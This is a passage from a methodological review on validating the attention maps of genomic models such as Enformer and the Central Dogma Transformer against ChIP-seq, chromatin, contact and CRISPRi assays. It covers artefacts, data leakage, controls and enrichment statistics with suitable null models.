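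The antibody may be the largest risk, because a poor one can give clean, repeatable peaks for the wrong protein. Two laboratories mapped the protein HDAC2 in K562 cells with different antibodies. Devailly and colleagues found that the most enriched motif was the GATA motif in one set of peaks and the motif for REST, a repressor, in the other. They trusted the GATA set more, because GATA1 is a master regulator of red blood cell development and K562 is a leukaemia line. Checking whether attention falls on HDAC2 sites would therefore test different things depending on which set was used. Consortia usually require two checks of an antibody, the first being whether it recognises the right protein in an immunoblot or under the microscope, but *A ChIP on the shoulder* notes that some researchers consider these guidelines too lax.

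Some regions appear to bind many different proteins. *Functional characteristics and computational model of abundant hyperactive loci* (Hudaiberdiev and Ovcharenko, 2024) combined 545 ChIP-seq experiments in the liver cancer line HepG2 and found that 5% of the bound loci contained 51% of all peaks. These 400-base-pair high-occupancy target (HOT) loci had peaks for an average of 125 proteins each, and about half lay in promoters. If a model attends to promoters that bind many proteins, its attention will therefore overlap the peaks of MAX, a protein present at 80% of HOT loci, even if the model has learned nothing about MAX.

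Researchers disagree about how much of this binding is real. Wreczycka, Franke and colleagues (2019), in *HOT or not*, examined ChIP-seq data from mice lacking the gene for the target protein, where any signal must be false. The false signal was stronger in regions with more apparent binding in 15 of 25 samples, but weaker in 9, so artefacts are unlikely to explain every HOT locus. Highly transcribed DNA seems especially prone to artefacts, and *Broadly Applicable Control Approaches Improve Accuracy of ChIP-Seq Data* describes such regions giving signal in unrelated experiments. But *Optimization of transcription factor binding map accuracy utilizing knockout-mouse models* identified at most 18 regions of this kind in its own data, and *High-resolution map of chromatin accessibility* holds that the vast majority of HOT loci are working promoters or enhancers. Both sides can be largely right,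 because a real promoter can still produce a false peak for a particular protein.

Repeating the comparison with several unrelated proteins helps show whether an attention map's overlap with CTCF peaks is specific to CTCF. If high-attention bins overlap CTCF peaks no more than they overlap the peaks of twenty other proteins, the result reflects DNA that many proteins bind rather than CTCF in particular. CTCF is less prone to this problem than the average protein, since only 21% of its HepG2 peaks lie in HOT loci, against an average of 65% per protein.

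The reference genome also creates false signals where it contains one copy of a repeat that cells have in many copies, because reads from all the copies pile up in one place. Amemiya, Kundaje and Boyle (2019), in *The ENCODE Blacklist*, searched control samples, which involve no antibody, for 1 kb windows with extreme read counts and merged them into a list of regions to exclude. In human ENCODE data, these regions contained 582 million of 2.5 billion uniquely aligned reads. They also made the repressor REST appear to bind alongside many activators, but this correlation disappeared when the regions were filtered out. The list is specific to one version of the genome, and converting its coordinates to another version doesn't work.

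There is also no single agreed exclusion list. *Beyond Blacklists* (Wall, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard list for the current human genome has 636 regions covering 227 million base pairs, while a manually curated alternative has 910 regions covering 72 million. When Wall and colleagues reran the original software on what should have been the same data, they got 1,273 regions. Much of the difference lies in telomeres and the short arms of chromosomes, so it will seldom matter near a given gene, though they noticed relevant genes in or beside excluded regions. The chosen list should be applied to the attention scores and the comparison positions as well as to the assay. Otherwise, a high-attention bin in an excluded region counts as a miss even though nobody has measured it.

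### From a peak to a binding site

A transcription factor recognises about 10 base pairs, but its ChIP-seq peak spans a few hundred. A peak of 400 base pairs touches four or five of Enformer's 128 bp bins, and the site usually lies in one of them, so most of the bins that count as hits don't contain the site. The problem is worse for SATORI, whose positions cover about six base pairs each. The peak may also contain no site at all, because ChIP-seq also detects proteins that are bound to another protein instead of directly to the DNA.

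A motif search scans the genome with a position weight matrix, a table of how often each base occurs at each position in the motif. It gives exact coordinates, but short motifs match by chance at many places where the transcription factor never binds.

UniBind, a public database, combines the two kinds of evidence. Riudavets Puig, Boddie and colleagues (2021) built it by adjusting each factor's matrix to each ChIP-seq experiment and scoring the sequences under the peaks. Real sites tend to score high and lie close to the summit, the point where most reads pile up. For each experiment, the software finds the score and distance thresholds that separate this cluster from the rest, and keeps the matches inside it. After discarding experiments whose peaks lacked the expected motif or showed no clustering around the summit, they had about 56 million sites for 644 factors in eight species. These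 sites are more conserved across species than matches from a motif search alone, which is independent evidence that many of them matter.

UniBind is precise, but it leaves out indirect binding and factors without a known motif, and it retains few sites for some proteins. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used it to check several methods of explaining DNA models. Of their roughly 103,500 sequences for CTCF, which included unbound ones for comparison, 41% had an annotated site. For TBP, a protein that binds at promoters, only 5% of about 44,000 did. A test on TBP sites therefore covers only a small and probably unrepresentative share of the places where ChIP-seq finds the protein. Using UniBind to check a method like SATORI, which identifies factors by matching its filters to motifs, is also somewhat circular. Both sides of the comparison depend on the same motif, so only the ChIP-seq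 half of UniBind's evidence is new.

### Open DNA and histone marks

Often the claim is only that a position is regulatory, not that a particular protein binds there. DNase-seq and ATAC-seq test this with an enzyme that works mainly where DNA is accessible. The enzyme cuts the DNA in DNase-seq and inserts short sequencing tags in ATAC-seq. Sequencing the ends of the resulting fragments gives the exact position of each cut or insertion, but a peak spans a few hundred base pairs. A peak shows that the DNA was open in a good share of the cells, and promoters, enhancers and CTCF sites can all produce one. Proteins can also occupy closed DNA. In *Characterization of human transcription factor function and patterns of gene regulation*, Moyers, Partridge and colleagues (2023) found a substantial number of closed regions in HepG2 where ChIP-seq showed several proteins.

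Histone marks help distinguish the kinds of open DNA. H3K27ac occurs at both active promoters and active enhancers, so it can't separate them on its own. The review *Computational methods for identifying enhancer-promoter interactions* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rule that H3K27ac and H3K4me1 together indicate an enhancer if H3K4me3 is absent and a promoter if it is present. ENCODE used similar rules to build a registry of candidate elements, which starts from DNase-seq peaks and requires supporting histone marks or CTCF binding. The registry listed 926,535 human elements at the time of *The UCSC Genome Browser database*.

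Histone marks such as H3K27ac sit on nucleosomes, while transcription factors mostly bind the gaps between them. The strongest H3K27ac signal is therefore often one or two of Enformer's bins away from the bound DNA, and a strict bin-by-bin comparison would count a correct position as wrong. Abbasova and colleagues report that nearly 70% of ENCODE's H3K27ac peaks in K562 overlapped ATAC-seq peaks, which mark open chromatin. A score that matches one assay will therefore mostly match the other, so agreement with both should not be counted as two separate confirmations.

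### Contacts between two positions

Hi-C is the most common assay for pairs of positions. Experimenters fix the folded chromosomes with formaldehyde, cut the DNA with an enzyme, and join cut ends that lie near each other. They then sequence the joined fragments to find which two places in the genome each one came from. The contact count for a pair of bins (stretches of the genome) is the number of joined fragments that link them. Counts fall steeply with distance along the chromosome, so any comparison with attention has to account for distance. A high count means that the two bins were close together in some of the millions of cells in the sample when the cells were fixed.

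Hi-C's resolution depends mainly on how many contacts the laboratory sequences. With bins of 5 kb, the human genome has about 620,000 bins and some 250 million pairs of bins less than 2 million base pairs apart. A billion contacts spread evenly over these pairs would give four per pair. Most contacts are between close neighbours, so a distant enhancer and its promoter would get fewer. With bins of 128 base pairs, to match Enformer, the same billion contacts would give about one for every 380 pairs. A zero in a Hi-C matrix therefore often results from too little sequencing. Micro-C uses an enzyme that cuts between nucleosomes, which allows a resolution of a few hundred base pairs in principle, but it still needs more reads to reach that resolution.

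ChIA-PET and HiChIP add an antibody step to keep only contacts at DNA that carries a chosen protein. This concentrates the reads on fewer pairs and supports a more specific claim. A ChIA-PET experiment on RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that transcribes most genes, is more relevant to enhancers than one on CTCF, which mostly reflects how the chromosome folds. However, both methods miss contacts without the chosen protein, and faults in the antibody cause errors in their results. Data are also scarce. *DeepChIA-PET* (Liu and Wang, 2023) reports 747 public ChIA-PET datasets, compared with 6,934 for Hi-C and 85,912 for ChIP-seq.

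Chromatin contacts are too common to show which enhancer acts on a gene. Hudaiberdiev and Ovcharenko found that 94% of high-occupancy target (HOT) loci, where many proteins bind, lay in regions with at least one significant contact. They did not determine whether the bound proteins cause the contacts or the contacts bring in the proteins.

### Effects on a gene

Binding is equally weak evidence of regulation. In *The Functional Consequences of Variation in Transcription Factor Binding*, Cusanovich, Pavlovic and colleagues (2014) reduced the amounts of 59 transcription factors and other chromatin proteins, one at a time, in a line of human immune cells. For the 29 with binding data, they counted a gene as a target if the factor bound within 10 kb of its start. Across these 29 factors, a median of 88.9% of targets showed no change in expression.

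That figure probably overstates how much binding has no effect on expression. The experiments left 10 to 50% of the factor's RNA in place, related factors may have compensated, and an enhancer within 10 kb of one gene may act on another. Yeast is easier to test because its regulatory sites usually lie within a few hundred base pairs of the gene. Even there, *Low overlap of transcription factor DNA binding and regulatory targets* (2025) found limited overlap between binding and regulation for nearly the full set of factors. A model might therefore be right to ignore many real binding sites when predicting expression, but its attention map would score worse against ChIP-seq for doing so.

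To test whether an element controls a gene, experimenters have to disturb the element. In CRISPRi, a guide RNA leads a form of the protein Cas9 that can't cut DNA to the element. The protein carries a repressor that shuts down the surrounding chromatin, typically over several hundred base pairs or more. The experimenters then measure which genes' expression changes. If a nearby gene's expression falls, the element very probably helps maintain that expression, unless the repression has spread to the gene's own promoter.

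Effects on distant genes need more caution because they can be indirect. *GFI1B*, one of the genes in Ota's case studies, encodes a transcription factor. Silencing it reduces the amount of that protein, which can change the expression of many genes on other chromosomes even though the DNA at the *GFI1B* locus is not their enhancer. Nearly all the genes in Ota's map lie outside the window around a silenced locus, so most of the responses are more likely to be indirect effects of this kind.

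A negative result is again weaker evidence than a positive one, because the guide may not have worked, a second enhancer may have compensated, or the change may have been too small to detect with the number of cells measured.

Reporter assays test only whether a short sequence can raise transcription by itself. *Recent advances in high-throughput approaches to dissect enhancer function* describes the large-scale version. Researchers synthesise thousands of sequences, place each one next to a weak promoter and a gene with a unique barcode, and put the constructs into cells. The amount of RNA with a given barcode shows how active the sequence paired with it is. *Massively parallel characterization of transcriptional regulatory elements* reports that 41.7% of the more than 680,000 sequences tested this way, drawn from three cell types, were active.

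Reporter assays suit models with short inputs, such as SATORI, because the cell and the model receive roughly the same few hundred bases. Comparing a sequence's activity with and without one motif also directly tests a highlighted position. But the assay tests the sequence outside its normal place in the genome, so the result can't show which gene it normally acts on, and a fragment may be inactive only because it lacks a neighbouring sequence it needs. The assays also produce false positives. In *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, 44% of ENCODE's candidate elements were active in one reporter assay, but so were 12% of background sequences.

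### Which cells the data come from

K562 appears throughout this literature because laboratories have run nearly every kind of assay on it, including large CRISPRi screens. It does not have the most data for every assay. Hudaiberdiev and Ovcharenko had 411 ChIP-seq experiments for K562, 545 for HepG2, and only 47 for the embryonic stem cell line H1. K562 also has extra copies of some parts of its chromosomes, which raise the read counts there in almost any assay.

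Using an assay from a different cell type can make a correct attention weight look like an error. Suppose a model trained on K562 expression attends to a GATA1 site near a red blood cell gene. ChIP-seq in K562 may confirm that GATA1 binds there, but ChIP-seq in HepG2, a liver cell line that doesn't use GATA1, would show no peak. The mismatch matters most for claims about enhancers, which the large reporter study found to be more specific to cell type than core promoters.

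Enformer produces a single attention map per locus for all cell types, so comparing it with K562 data alone will wrongly count attention to sites active only in other cells as errors. Pooling assays from many cell types avoids this, but a match then shows only that a site is regulatory somewhere in the body, and a large enough pool matches almost anything. UniBind's pooled human sites already cover 6% of the genome, and a considerably larger share of 128 bp bins contain at least one. It seems better to test several cell types separately and report all of them. For a model that predicts one cell type, the assay should come from that cell type, preferably the same cell line.

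| Claim | Suitable assay | Resolution | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given protein is present here | ChIP-seq | A few hundred bp | Poor antibodies, and busy regions that give peaks for almost any protein |
| A given protein is present here, more exactly | CUT&RUN | About 20 bp for two yeast factors | Cuts at DNA that only touches the protein's site |
| A given factor binds this DNA directly | UniBind sites | About 10 bp | Omits indirect binding and factors without a known motif |
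| This DNA is accessible | DNase-seq, ATAC-seq | A few hundred bp | Does not separate enhancers from other open DNA |
| This is an active promoter or enhancer | H3K27ac with H3K4me1 and H3K4me3 | Several hundred bp or more | The signal often lies beside the bound DNA |
| These two positions touch | Hi-C, Micro-C | Usually 5 to 10 kb, finer for Micro-C | Too few reads per pair |
| These two positions touch where a given protein sits | ChIA-PET, HiChIP | Usually 5 to 10 kb | Misses contacts without that protein |
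| This element controls this gene | CRISPRi | Several hundred bp or more | Indirect effects, and second enhancers that hide a real one |
| This short sequence can raise transcription | Reporter assay | The tested fragment, often about 200 bp | Removes the sequence from its place in the genome |

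## Making sure the assay is independent of the model

An assay can accurately measure the right thing and still be a poor check on an attention map. If a model was trained on ChIP-seq data to predict CTCF binding, its attention to CTCF sites may show only that the training worked. Agreement between the map and the assay is weaker evidence when more of the assay's information has reached the model through its training data, its inputs, or choices its developers made after seeing results.

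### Degrees of independence

An assay can be independent of one model but not of another. CRISPRi effects in K562 are new information for a model that learned only from DNA sequence, but the Central Dogma Transformer was trained on such effects.

| Relation of the assay to the training data | Example | What agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Same assay, same cell type | Enformer's attention and K562 ChIP-seq for CTCF | Very little |
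| Same protein, another experiment | The same attention and CTCF peaks from another laboratory | Protection against errors in one experiment |
| Different assay that the training data largely predict | Hi-C, for a model that learned from CTCF and DNase data | Something, after subtracting what those data predict by themselves |
| Assay unrelated to the training data | CRISPRi effects, for DNABERT-2, which learned only from DNA sequence | The most |

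The third row is the easiest to misjudge because a Hi-C matrix looks unlike a ChIP-seq track. But *Epiphany* describes a model that predicts Hi-C maps from five tracks along the genome, including CTCF, DNase and H3K27ac. A model that has learned these tracks could therefore produce a Hi-C-like map without learning anything more about how chromosomes fold.

### Frozen embeddings

An assay can reach a model indirectly, as in Central Dogma Transformer II. The DNA enters this model as Enformer embeddings, and Enformer's training data included ChIP-seq for CTCF. Ota writes that the model's attention maps "recover known regulatory structure without supervision", and counts the CTCF sites as part of that structure. This fairly describes Ota's own training, which used only CRISPRi responses, but not Enformer's. In the first paper of the series, Ota mentions Enformer's training, then writes in the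 next section that the model received "no CTCF ChIP-seq data".

Enformer's output layer computes all its human tracks from the 3,072 numbers in each bin's embedding, using one linear step and a function that keeps the results positive. The model therefore already contains weights that turn an embedding into predicted CTCF binding, for the same 896 bins that Ota uses. *Leveraging human-trained neural networks for cross-species chromatin regulation annotations* describes extracting Enformer's CTCF predictions for five tissues, and also applies Enformer to the seabass genome.

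For the analysis of 28 genes, Ota used a second file of K562 CTCF peaks to check that the result didn't depend on one set of peak calls. This is a sensible precaution against peak-calling errors, but the leak affects both comparisons because both files list places where CTCF binds in K562, which the embeddings help to predict. Ota's permutation tests can't detect the leak either. They show that attention and peaks line up better than chance, which a leak would also cause.

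Ota anticipates the objection and accepts that the embeddings "already encode regulatory element positions", but replies that a projection from 3,072 to 512 dimensions and two self-attention layers, all trained on perturbation data, transform the embeddings before they reach cross-attention. Ota adds that Enformer receives no information about cell type, so its embeddings describe regulatory elements in general, whereas training on K562 responses makes the attention maps specific to K562.

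This reply is plausible but incomplete, because a transformation can change every number in a vector without losing any information. The self-attention layers in the first version also have residual connections, which carry the old vector forward, and the second version follows the same design. Enformer's output layer computes the tracks for all cell types from the same embedding, so information specific to K562 is available before Ota's training begins.

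The third version offers some support for Ota's position. Ota reports that average CTCF enrichment rose from 6.6 to 8.6 when the model also learned to predict proteins, although the published second paper gives 7.67 for the earlier model, which would make the rise smaller. Both versions use frozen Enformer embeddings, so the trained layers probably made the difference. But the extra training may only have made those layers better at extracting CTCF information that Enformer supplied.

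### Four controls

Four controls would help separate Enformer's contribution from that of the perturbation data, and Ota reports none of them. Each control repeats the published calculation with the same loci, peaks and cut-off of 89 bins, but ranks the bins by a different score.

| Control | Score for each bin | What an enrichment close to the trained model's would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | Distance of the bin's embedding from the average embedding | CTCF sites stand out before Ota's training |
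| Untrained layers | Cross-attention from the same architecture with random weights | The match doesn't require perturbation data |
| Linear probe | CTCF signal predicted from the embedding by a linear regression fitted on other chromosomes | The embeddings contain enough information to find the sites |
| Motif scan | Best match to CTCF's position weight matrix | Recognising a known sequence pattern is enough |

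The untrained layers are the most direct test of Ota's reply, but they need many random starts. A bin with an unusual embedding tends to have unusual dot products, and these may be high under one set of random weights and low under another. The average over many starts could therefore look modest even if some starts match the trained model, so a study should report the whole spread.

A stricter version would shuffle the responses among the silenced loci before training the model. The layers would get the same amount of training, but the DNA would no longer have a real connection to the responses. If the CTCF enrichment persisted, the perturbation data could not be its source.

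The linear probe will probably do very well, since Enformer's training encouraged embeddings from which a linear step can predict CTCF. The probe is most useful for comparing high-attention bins with other bins that have similar probe scores. Suppose 50 bins have nearly the same score, and 20 of them are high-attention bins. If 12 of these 20 and 18 of the other 30 contain a CTCF site, the rate is 60% in both groups, and attention adds no information about CTCF beyond the probe score.

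Ota's claim about cell type needs its own comparison, between CTCF sites bound in K562 and sites that have equally good motifs but are bound only in other cells. This comparison should also match the sites on probe score, because Enformer has already learned some of these differences.

Another option is to replace Enformer with a different DNA model, as Ota suggests. Two of Ota's suggested replacements, Borzoi and AlphaGenome, also learned from assay tracks, so they would not solve the problem. A DNA language model such as Evo 2 learned from sequence alone. If the enrichment persisted after that replacement and exceeded what a motif scan achieves, it would be much better evidence that the model learned something about CTCF from the perturbation data.

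The same kind of control applies to models that read lists of genes, where the simple alternative to attention is the correlation between two genes' expression. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* found no significant difference between attention and correlation in T cells (*p* = 0.81 for one layer), but with only seven observations, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

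### Assay data as input

CREaTor's dependence on assays is easier to see, because it reads DNase and ChIP-seq signals directly. *CREaTor* proposes that some CTCF sites help transcription. These sites are rich in the histone mark H3K36me3 and lie near highly expressed genes. But the model took CTCF and H3K36me3 as inputs and was trained to predict gene expression, so finding the three together is weak evidence that it discovered a new role for CTCF.

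The paper also reports higher attention between CTCF-bound elements on either side of the same TAD than between other pairs of CTCF-bound elements. This is a better comparison, since all the elements bind CTCF and CREaTor never received TAD positions. But CTCF often binds more strongly at boundaries, and the model's input included the strength of the CTCF signal. The two groups of pairs would need similar CTCF signals and similar distances between elements before the result could show that attention reflects the TADs themselves.

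Contact data are more informative because CREaTor was not trained on them. Its attention in K562 drops across K562 boundaries but not across boundaries found only in GM12878, a B-cell line. However, the boundary lists came from preciseTAD, which predicts boundaries partly from binding data for CTCF and other proteins, so some CTCF information may have entered both sides of the comparison. Similarly, CREaTor's attention was tested against ChIA-PET contacts at RNA polymerase II, although the model's inputs included ChIP-seq for polymerase II.

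CRISPRi data are further removed from the inputs because they record effects on genes. The two are still related, since elements with strong H3K27ac near a gene are more likely to affect it. Any model that takes assay data as input therefore needs a baseline that requires no trained model, such as H3K27ac signal divided by distance. CREaTor's attention did better than this baseline on CRISPRi data.

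### A histone mark left out of training

*Attend and Predict* (Singh, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to keep the assay separate from the model. Its model, AttentiveChrome, uses recurrent networks with attention instead of a transformer. It takes five histone marks as input, in 100 bins of 100 base pairs around a gene's start, and predicts whether the gene's expression is high or low. For each mark, attention assigns one weight to every bin.

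Singh and colleagues left H3K27ac out of training because data were not available for all 56 cell types, then used it as a check in three of those cell types. They took the attention weights for H3K4me3, a promoter mark, and correlated them across the 100 bins with average H3K27ac counts at active genes. The correlations were 0.90 in the stem cell line H1, 0.85 in GM12878 and 0.90 in K562. The correlations for saliency maps, which use gradients, were 0.18, −0.14 and 0.22. But the saliency maps came from a different model, a convolutional network, so the gap may be due to the model as well as the method.

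The inputs largely predict H3K27ac, which makes the high correlations less impressive. Both H3K4me3 and H3K27ac are strong around the starts of active genes, and averaging over thousands of genes leaves two smooth profiles with most of their signal in the same place. The main paper does not give the correlation between the raw H3K4me3 signal and H3K27ac, which is the control needed here. If that correlation were also about 0.9, attention would have added nothing to the input. A better test would compare attention with H3K27ac gene by gene, after subtracting the average profile of each.

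These doubts are about the comparison, not AttentiveChrome's predictions. *Accurate and highly interpretable prediction of gene expression from histone modifications* reports reproducing those predictions for 55 of the 56 cell types.

### Leaks through the choice of loci

The DNA used in a check may also overlap or closely resemble the DNA used to train the model. For the first Central Dogma Transformer, Ota assigned each enhancer to either training or validation to prevent leakage. But the model takes in about 115 kb around each enhancer, so if two enhancers 20 kb apart are split between training and validation, their windows share about 83% of their DNA. Splitting by chromosome avoids this overlap, but duplicated genes can still put nearly the same sequence on two chromosomes, so related sequences should also be kept on the same side of the split.

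A model tested on a new cell type has still seen the same loci in training, unless those were held out too. *CREaTor* reports an average correlation of 0.90 between predicted and measured expression across the chromosomes of K562, the held-out cell line. On chromosomes 8 and 9, which the developers excluded from training in every cell type, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.81. The developers suggest that the other chromosomes were easier partly because many genes have similar expression in all cells. An attention check on this model should therefore report results for chromosomes 8 and 9 separately.

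In Ota's CTCF analysis, 23 of the 28 genes had been silencing targets in training. In the third version's per-gene results, enrichment averages 8.8 for the five held-out genes and 8.5 for the 22 training genes with CTCF sites. This rough comparison suggests that memorising the training loci doesn't explain the match, but it can't rule out a leak through the embeddings, which would raise both averages.

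One of the held-out genes, *CD44*, also lies in a region that Avsec and colleagues excluded from Enformer's training. Enformer therefore can't have memorised the CTCF positions at that locus, but it could still recognise the sites from what it had learned elsewhere in the genome, so holding out DNA can't replace the embedding controls.

Finally, developers can leak information by choosing a layer or head after seeing how well it matches the assay. In Ota's permutation test, random bins gave an average enrichment of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.27. If unrelated heads varied by chance as much as these bins, the best of eight would reach about 1.4 on average, and the best of Enformer's 88 maps about 1.7. This is far too little to explain Ota's result, but it could make an unrelated head look modestly enriched. Developers should choose the layer or head using training loci and fix that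 choice before anyone examines the test loci.

The same applies to choices about the model. Ota compared versions with 9,335 and 2,361 genes on the five held-out loci and continued with the smaller set, which predicted better and had more structured attention maps. Those loci therefore helped select the model, although CTCF overlap was not the stated criterion. CREaTor's developers tried two ways of scoring enhancers with GraphReg, a competing model, and reported whichever worked better. This choice favoured GraphReg, which makes CREaTor's advantage over it more convincing.

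## Measuring overlap with binding sites and open DNA

After choosing a score and an independent assay, researchers measure how much the high-attention bins overlap the assay's features and compare that with the overlap expected by chance. The observed overlap is easy to count, but the chance level has to be estimated with a null model, a procedure that generates comparison sets with no real link between attention and assay. The same overlap can look like strong evidence or no evidence, depending on the null model. The CTCF results for the Central Dogma Transformer are a good example because Ota published the counts for every gene.

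### One gene by hand

In Central Dogma Transformer III, the window around the gene *CD55* has 896 bins and four CTCF sites. Three of the sites lie in the 89 bins with the highest attention. If each site occupies one bin, all the bins can be counted in a two-by-two table, divided by whether they are in the high-attention group and whether they contain a CTCF site.

| | CTCF site | No CTCF site | Total |
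|---|---|---|---|
| High attention | 3 | 86 | 89 |
| Other bins | 1 | 806 | 807 |
| Total | 4 | 892 | 896 |

Fold enrichment is the observed overlap divided by the expected overlap. The 89 bins make up about 10% of the window, so 89 random bins would contain an average of about 0.4 sites out of the four. The observed overlap is 3 sites, so the fold enrichment is about 3 / 0.4 = 7.5.

The odds ratio divides the odds of finding a site in high-attention bins, 3 to 86, by the odds elsewhere, 1 to 806, which gives (3 × 806) / (86 × 1), or 28.1. If all four sites were in high-attention bins, the 1 would become 0 and the ratio would be infinite. Ota therefore adds 0.5 to every cell, known as the Haldane correction, which lowers the ratio for *CD55* to 21.8. With all four sites in high-attention bins, the corrected ratio would be 85, but adding 0.1 instead of 0.5 would make it 389. When a cell is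 0, the size of the odds ratio therefore depends mostly on the correction.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of at least this much overlap if every set of 89 bins were equally likely:

$$P(X\ge 3)=\frac{\binom{89}{3}\binom{807}{1}+\binom{89}{4}}{\binom{896}{4}}\approx 0.0035$$

Unlike fold enrichment, the *p*-value takes the number of sites into account. A gene with only two sites, both at the top, has a fold enrichment of 10 but a *p*-value of 0.0098. *CD55* therefore provides stronger evidence than this gene, despite its lower enrichment. *ICAM1*, with seven of eight sites at the top, has an enrichment of 8.75 and a *p*-value of about 0.0000006.

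These calculations take the number of bins in the table as given, but the odds ratio depends on it. If we doubled the window by adding 896 bins with low attention and no CTCF sites, the uncorrected odds ratio for *CD55* would rise from 28 to 59, even though the model and the sites had not changed. The problem is worse when comparing lists of regions from the whole genome. *MoCoLo* points out that the analyst then has to infer how many regions belong to neither list.

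### The CTCF results over all genes

Ota reports a mean CTCF enrichment of 7.67 over 28 genes for Central Dogma Transformer II, with 21 genes above 5. The reported mean for version III is 8.59 over 27 genes, excluding *MSR1*, which has no CTCF sites in its window.

Both means are close to the maximum of 10. Of the 14 genes that reach it in version III, four (*ITGB1*, *ENTPD1*, *KLRD1* and *TFRC*) have only two sites each, whereas *CD40* has nine. A mean over genes counts the two sites of *TFRC* as heavily as the nine of *CD40*. Pooling the sites gives each one equal weight. The 27 windows contain 122 sites, of which 104 (85%) lie in high-attention bins, so the pooled enrichment is about 8.5. This is almost the same as the mean over genes, so the genes with few sites did not inflate that mean.

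Ota also reports that all 27 genes exceed an enrichment of 2, but the evidence comes from the total across genes rather than from each gene's score. Seventeen of the genes have four sites or fewer, so a single site among the top bins is enough to pass. At a gene with four sites, 34% of random sets of 89 bins would pass. The lowest score, 3.33 for *IL21R*, comes from two of six sites and has a *p*-value of about 0.11.

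Fold enrichment also doesn't show how many high-attention bins lack a CTCF site. Across the 27 windows, only about 4% of the 2,403 high-attention bins contain one of the 122 sites. The cut-off largely explains this low percentage, since with 89 high-attention bins and four or five sites per window, even a perfect map would reach only 5%. A stricter test would select as many bins as there are sites and count how many contain a site.

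Ota credits the protein data with a 30% improvement in CTCF enrichment, measured against a value of 6.6 for version II. Measured against the published mean of 7.67, the improvement is 12%. If that mean counts *MSR1* as zero, leaving the gene out would raise it to 7.95 and reduce the improvement to 8%. The 6.6 may come from an earlier training run, because the version III paper also reports a lower mean correlation for version II's RNA predictions (0.804) than the published paper does (0.84). If so, 30% would be a fair before-and-after comparison for that run, but the published version II achieved about half of the gain without protein data.

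### Open DNA and histone marks

For the five held-out genes, Ota compared the attention of version II with five K562 assays: CTCF, DNase-seq and three histone marks. *CD44* had no H3K27ac peaks in its window, which left 24 combinations of gene and assay. Fisher's test gave a *p*-value below 0.001 in 23 of them. The highest odds ratios were 201 for DNase at *GFI1B* and 28 for CTCF at *CD52*. The odds ratios for H3K27ac ranged from 4 to 11.

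These are odds ratios, so they are not capped at 10 and cannot be compared with the mean of 7.67. For example, if 24 of the 89 high-attention bins and one of the other 807 bins were open, the corrected odds ratio would be 201 and the fold enrichment would be 9.7. If one of those 24 open bins moved out of the high-attention group, the odds ratio would fall to 114 and the fold enrichment to 9.3. An odds ratio of 201 therefore shows that nearly all the open DNA in the window has high attention, but its exact value means little.

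### Why neighbouring bins are not independent

Fisher's test treats the bins as independent, and so does a permutation test that repeatedly picks 89 bins at random. But genomic features come in runs, because DNase peaks and histone marks often cover several bins and binding sites cluster in regulatory regions. Attention also tends to come in runs, because the model's convolution and self-attention layers give neighbouring bins similar vectors.

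Treating neighbouring bins as independent can greatly understate the chance that a whole peak falls in high-attention bins. In an invented example, a window of 900 bins has 90 high-attention bins in nine separate runs of ten, and a DNase peak covers four neighbouring bins. If the bins were independent, the chance of all four having high attention would be 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But a four-bin peak fits inside a run of ten in seven positions, so a peak placed at random would fall entirely within one of the nine runs in 63 of about 900 positions, or 7% of the time.

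Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve (2014), in *Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data*, give the general reason. Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if bin *i* has high attention in a random draw, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if it has the assay's feature. The overlap *T* = (1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ*X*ᵢ then has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(T)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j y_i\,y_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j)$$

When attention comes in runs, the covariance between neighbouring bins is positive, which makes the overlap vary more from draw to draw. A high overlap is then less surprising. The covariance terms count only where both bins have the feature, since otherwise *y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ is 0. The runs therefore affect isolated CTCF sites much less than DNase peaks and histone marks that cover several bins.

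Ferkingstad and colleagues compared null models on real and simulated data. They tested whether binding sites of the transcription factor MitF fall inside genes more often than expected in 73 chromosome regions. After correction for multiple testing, nine regions were significant when they placed the sites at random, but none were when they shuffled the sites and kept the distances between them. In simulated pairs of unrelated tracks with clustered sites, random placement gave false positives in 17 to 19 of 100 tests, depending on how they calculated the *p*-value, while preserving the distances gave none. The combined binding of all the transcription factors they studied was strongly associated with enhancers under either null model, so a stricter null model does not remove real associations.

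In *bootRanges*, Mu, Davis and colleagues (2023) found a similar difference when they compared open DNA in liver with genetic variants linked to cholesterol. The observed overlap was 18.5 standard deviations above the average overlap from shuffling the variants individually, but only about 4 above the average from resampling whole blocks of the genome (the block bootstrap). The association remained significant, but shuffling had greatly exaggerated the evidence for it. They recommend blocks of 300 to 600 kb for these data, which is several times the length of a Central Dogma Transformer window. For a study like Ota's, the natural block is therefore the whole window.

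### Shifting the attention profile

Within a single window, a circular shift preserves the runs. The analyst slides the attention profile along the window by a random number of bins, moves whatever falls off one end to the other, and counts the overlap again. If *k* of *N* shifts produce at least as much overlap as observed, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Adding 1 counts the observed arrangement and prevents a *p*-value of zero.

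The wrap-around creates an artificial break where the two ends meet. Mrkvička, Dvořák and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the random shift approach for testing in spatial statistics*, showed that this break produces too many false positives. They suggest shifting without wrapping, computing the statistic only where the two tracks still overlap, and correcting for the smaller amount of data. The error is often tolerable. *Nonparametric testing of the covariate significance for spatial point patterns* (2022) cites simulations in which circular shifts came close to the nominal error rate when neighbouring values were not very strongly correlated.

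A short window also limits how small a *p*-value can be. With 896 bins there are only 895 different shifts, so one gene's *p*-value can't properly fall below 1/896, or 0.0011. The 1,000 shifts that Ota used for each test must include repeats. Shifting by one or two bins also often leaves most of the overlap in place, so a broad match rarely gets a *p*-value as low as 0.0011. Shifting all the windows independently and recalculating the mean each time avoids the limit, because there are vastly more possible combinations.

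Shifts can also correct for trying several cut-offs. *Convergence of evidence from a methylome-wide CpG-SNP association study and GWAS* describes how the software shiftR applies the same set of cut-offs to every shifted dataset and keeps the most significant result from each. It then compares the best observed result with these. This would suit Ota's check of cut-offs between 5% and 20%.

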